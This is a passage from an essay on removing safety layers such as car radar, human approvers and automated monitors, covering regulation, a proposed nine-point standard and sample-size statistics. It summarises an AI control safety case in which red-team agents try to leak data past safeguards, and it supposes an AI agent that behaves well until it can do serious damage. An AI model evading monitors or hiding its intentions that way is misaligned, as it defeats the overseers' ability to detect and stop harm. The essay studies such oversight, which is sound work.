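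The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains. The amended law also clarifies that a component is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. An automated monitor in a regulated product could meet that definition, while software that only makes the product more convenient would not.

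The AI Act requires a new assessment for a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the original assessment didn't plan for and that affects whether the system complies or what it is for. Removing the human reviewer from a hiring system could qualify. But for most of the listed uses, the provider carries out the assessment itself. General coding agents and content moderation aren't on the list, so these duties wouldn't normally cover Anthropic's auto mode or Meta's switch to AI moderators. They mostly don't cover cars either, because the EU regulates vehicles under separate laws.

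| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Would removing a layer later trigger a new review? |
|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | Voluntary | The company should revise its safety case, but needs no outside approval |
| UN Regulation 185 | Expected to take effect in January 2027 | Probably, by the approval authority |
| Global Technical Regulation 26 in the US | Not binding | No |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Law, with detailed rules still to come | Depends on those rules |
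| EU AI Act's high-risk duties | Apply from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, if the change is a substantial modification |

None of these rules makes a company measure what the layer was catching before it takes the layer away.

### Safety cases for AI systems

Researchers have proposed safety cases for advanced AI too. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues describe four ways to argue that an AI system won't cause a catastrophe. A developer can argue that the system isn't capable of causing one, that safeguards would prevent one, that the system can be trusted not to try, or that trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe. Oversight layers matter most to the argument about safeguards, which researchers call a control argument.

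In *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (2025), Tomek Korbak and colleagues consider a hypothetical AI agent that works inside an AI company and could leak sensitive data. A red team, testers who play the attacker, builds versions of the agent that try to leak data past the safeguards. The developer then has to defend three claims: that the red team brought out the agent's full ability to leak data, that the safeguards work at least as well in real use as in the test, and that the developer's estimate of the risk in real use is cautious.

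A red team could measure what a single layer adds. Suppose it makes 500 attempts against a software monitor backed by a human reviewer, and five succeed. If 40 would have succeeded against the monitor alone, the reviewer caught 35 of the 40 attempts that the monitor missed. Removing the reviewer would multiply successful attacks by eight. The estimate depends on the red team's skill, since a more capable agent might find attacks that the testers didn't think of. The developer would also have to repeat the test for each new model.

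### A proposed standard

The nine requirements below are a synthesis, and no regulator has adopted them as a set. They combine practices from aviation and nuclear power with lessons from AECL, Uber, Boeing and Tesla. Before removing a layer, a company should:

1. Name the failures that the layer catches. Engineers can't check whether anything else will catch a hazard they haven't listed. AECL left software errors out of its safety analysis, so the analysis couldn't show what the older machine's interlocks had been protecting patients from.
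2. Record what the layer catches that every other layer missed, how bad each outcome would have been, and what harm the layer itself does. Severity matters because preventing two deaths is worth more than preventing a hundred scrapes.
3. Run the system without relying on the layer while the layer still operates. A car can drive using its cameras while the radar records what they miss and stays ready to trigger emergency braking. Engineers then get the evidence without exposing anyone to the full risk.
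4. Test the remaining layers where they are weakest. If 1% of driving is in fog, a system that fails half its tests in fog and none elsewhere will still pass 99.5% of tests drawn from ordinary driving.
5. Look for common causes. Low sun can blind a camera and a driver at the same moment, so the driver is a weaker backup than average performance suggests.
6. State a statistical limit on how often the system could fail without the layer. "No failures" means little unless people know how many chances it had to fail.
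7. Show that the system can tell when it is impaired. A car that doesn't detect fog will carry on at full speed, and fewer layers remain to correct it.
8. Remove the layer in stages, and fix beforehand the results that would bring it back. Once the savings are in the budget, managers have a reason to explain away a bad month.
9. Have someone independent of the budget decide. That person needs access to the evidence and the power to refuse.

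The last requirement doesn't always call for an outside reviewer. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the US car industry, complained that the draft UN template didn't specify whether an independent reviewer had to come from outside the company. It wanted to allow internal reviewers with enough organisational separation. That seems reasonable for moderate risks, since an employee may understand the system better than an outsider. For layers that prevent deaths, an outside reviewer is safer, because even an independent department shares the company's interest in saving money. Boeing, for example, did much of its own certification work on the 737 MAX under powers delegated by the FAA.

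The company also needs to renew the evidence when the system changes, because a layer that was redundant with last year's software may now be catching new failures. Consumer Reports (2026) argued in its comments on the draft that a manufacturer can't establish the safety of an automated car by documenting it once.

### Replacing a human approval step

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to change a live customer database, and a person must approve each change. The company wants to replace the person with an automated check. It tests the check on ten actions it knows are harmful, and the check blocks all ten.

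If the check's true miss rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of blocking all ten harmful test cases is (1 − p)^10, which is about 5% when p is 26%. So at 95% confidence, the check could still miss up to 26% of harmful actions. To show a miss rate under 1% at the same confidence, the company needs 299 harmful cases without a miss, since 0.99^299 is just under 5%. If the check misses one, the company needs 473 cases in total.

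The table shows how many clean cases it takes to rule out other miss rates. In the last column, the agent is assumed to attempt 200 harmful actions a year.

| Miss rate to rule out | Harmful cases needed without a miss | Harmful actions missed per year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 100 |
| 20% | 14 | 40 |
| 10% | 29 | 20 |
| 1% | 299 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 0.2 |

The number of cases needed depends partly on how often the human approver misses harmful actions. If the approver misses half of them, catching ten out of ten is good evidence that the automated check does better. If the approver misses only 5%, the check must catch 59 out of 59 to show that it is no worse. The company should also consider keeping both the check and the approver. If the check misses 1% of harmful actions and the approver would catch half of those, the approver prevents one bad database change a year. That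 might be worth less than an approver's salary, depending on what the change could destroy.

The test cases also have to resemble what the agent will do in use. Ten versions of the same mistake are closer to one case than to ten. Cases that engineers used to improve the check are weak evidence, because the check may be fitted to those cases. The company has to run the check on harmless actions too, since a program that blocks everything would pass all 299 tests.

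It could collect real cases by having the human approver and the software judge every action separately for a while, without showing the approver the software's decision. If the approver catches 80% of harmful actions, this would produce about 160 cases a year, so it would take nearly two years to collect 299. These cases would leave out the harmful actions the approver missed, so an expert should also closely examine a sample of the riskier actions that both let through. A red team could supply more cases much faster by steering the agent into harmful actions in a copy of the database.

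The company could then remove the approver in stages, starting with changes it can undo from a backup. Suppose that during this first stage it secretly inserts 300 new harmful test actions, arranged so that they can't do any damage, and agrees beforehand to bring the approver back if the check misses eight or more. A check that misses 1% of harmful actions in the long run would have about a 1% chance of missing that many, while one that misses 5% would have about a 98% chance. The company should also bring the approver back immediately if the check misses even one real action that permanently destroys data.

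### Tesla's radar against the standard

Nobody required Tesla to meet a standard like this in 2021. The table shows how much of the evidence is public now.

| Requirement | Does the public record show it? | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Name the failures that radar catches | Partly | Tesla described radar's errors in detail, but not the hazards it caught |
| Record its catches and their severity | No | Tesla examined disagreements between radar and cameras, but hasn't published how often radar was right |
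| Run without relying on radar while it still operates | Yes | The camera network ran in shadow mode in cars that had radar |
| Test the cameras where they are weakest | No | NHTSA has asked Tesla for its tests in poor visibility |
| Look for common causes | No | Tesla hasn't published a study of conditions that impair both the cameras and the driver |
| State a statistical limit | No | Three weeks after sales began, Tesla had no crash rate for the new system |
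| Show that the system knows when it is impaired | No | In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, warnings came just before impact or not at all |
| Remove in stages, with triggers for restoration | Partly | Tesla began with two models in North America and limited Autosteer's speed, but announced no triggers |
| Have someone independent of the budget decide | No | Musk reportedly overruled his engineers, and no regulator had to approve |

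A "no" means the evidence isn't public, though Tesla may have some of it. Tesla has asked NHTSA to keep much of its material confidential, and its answers to the agency's July questions could fill several gaps. The most important gap is the missing record of catches, because without it outsiders can't tell whether removing radar reduced safety a lot or hardly at all.

### The cost of waiting

Strict proof takes time, and people may die while a safer technology is held back. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND made this argument in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared allowing automated cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. In nearly all the futures they modelled, allowing the cars earlier saved more lives, often hundreds of thousands over several decades, because the cars replaced human drivers sooner and kept improving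 once in use.

This is a strong argument against demanding near-perfection, but it assumes the cars are already 10% safer, and a company needs evidence to know that. The argument also applies much better to some layers than others. A robotaxi company can't expand very far while it pays an employee to sit in every car, so keeping safety monitors could delay the benefits of safer driving. Keeping a radar in a car that people already drive, by contrast, mostly costs money.

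Even for safety monitors, requiring 95% confidence can be too strict. Suppose that removing them would let a company replace a billion miles of human driving in a year, in which about 12 people would die. The switch would save six lives that year if the robotaxis are twice as safe as human drivers, and cause 12 more deaths if they are twice as dangerous. Counting only deaths in that year, replacing all the miles at once saves lives on average if the chance that the robotaxis are the safer kind is above two-thirds. When that chance is between two-thirds and 95%, a 95% requirement would therefore lead to more deaths on average.

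The company could drive 10 million miles first, though, rather than a billion or none. If removing the layer is a mistake, the expected toll over those miles is about 0.12 extra deaths, and the company will learn a lot from minor crashes and injuries before it expands. Removing the layer in stages therefore addresses much of this objection, as long as the company can move quickly when the results are good.

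Carmakers also worry that reviews will be slow. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argued that heavy documentation could slow software improvements, and that no country yet has the expertise to assess safety cases in the depth the UN draft envisaged. The draft also set no time limit for a decision. Regulators could address these problems by setting a deadline and reserving the full review for changes that remove a layer, while letting companies handle routine updates with lighter checks. The alliance reasonably asked that small adjustments not require full recertification, but removing every radar from a car is too large a change to qualify.

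The alliance's concern about lawsuits is harder to answer. If a company records every hazard its radar caught and later removes the radar, lawyers could use the record against it, which gives the company a reason not to keep one. The alliance wants to prevent internal safety analyses from being used as admissions in court. Some protection might be worth granting in return for an honest record, provided regulators can still see everything.

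### Rare harms and harmful layers

When a harm is too rare to measure directly, a company can instead count how often the layer catches a problem, much as regulators counted engine shutdowns on twin-engine airliners.

If a safety layer never catches a hazard that the other layers missed, that can be evidence for removing it. Suppose a radar operates for a billion miles and never detects a hazard that the cameras missed. By the rule of three, it probably makes fewer than three such catches per billion miles. If one catch in ten prevents a death, the radar saves at most about 0.3 lives per billion miles, compared with roughly 12 deaths over the same distance with human drivers. A company could make a good case for removing it. But if the radar had operated for only 10 million miles, the same calculation would give an upper limit of 30 lives saved per billion miles, and the lack of catches would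 be very weak evidence for removal.

This approach fails for disasters that come without warnings or near misses to count. One example might be an AI agent that behaves well until it has an opportunity to do serious damage. Red-team tests can help, but nobody can be sure the testers have thought of the right attack. When the possible harm is catastrophic and the evidence can't establish a useful upper limit on it, the company should keep the layer or replace it with one that works on a different principle.

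Some layers do more harm than good, and a strict standard could keep them in place. The company should therefore record the harm a layer causes as well as the failures it catches, and compare the two in the same units. If a layer is injuring people now, the company should be able to switch it off immediately and collect the remaining evidence afterwards. It should first consider fixing the layer, as Uber did when it changed its radar's frequency so that the Volvo's emergency braking could stay on.

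A standard for removing layers could also discourage companies from adding them. An engineer may not install an experimental monitor if removing it would require months of study. Companies could avoid this by labelling new layers as trials, with an end date and a test of whether they are useful. The full standard would then apply only to layers that other people or the safety case have come to rely on.

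### Who should bear the burden of proof?

The company should have to prove that removing a layer is safe, because it has the data and gains from the removal. US nuclear regulation puts this burden on the operator. In US car regulation, the burden falls on NHTSA, and Tesla's owners have been driving without radar for more than five years while the agency investigates.

How sure the company needs to be depends on what a mistake would cost. Let G be the gain from a correct removal and L the loss from a wrong one, in the same units. On average, removal is worthwhile if the probability that it is correct is greater than L / (L + G). In the robotaxi example, L is 12 lives and G is six, which gives two-thirds. If a wrong removal would do 19 times as much harm as a correct one would do good, the company should be 95% sure. At 99 times, it should be 99% sure. (This is an overall judgement about probability.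 A test result with a 95% confidence limit is one input to it.)

L rises with the severity of the possible harm. A company could reasonably drop human review after a few spot checks if an AI tool sorts holiday photographs and the user can undo its mistakes, but it should meet all nine requirements if an agent can delete a hospital's records. A company that counts only its own losses will set L too low, so an independent reviewer should count the harm to everyone.

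Making the removal easy to reverse lowers L. A company that can restore a human approver the same afternoon risks only the harm done before it notices the problem, so it can act on weaker evidence. Tesla needed much stronger evidence to build new cars without radar than to switch off radar in older cars through software, because it could in principle have reversed the software change.

Tesla could have limited the harm from a mistake by continuing to fit radar to a small share of new cars. At $100 per radar and 90,000 cars a month, equipping one car in twenty would have cost about $5.4 million a year, compared with $108 million for all of them. Those cars would have kept recording the hazards that radar detected and the cameras missed.
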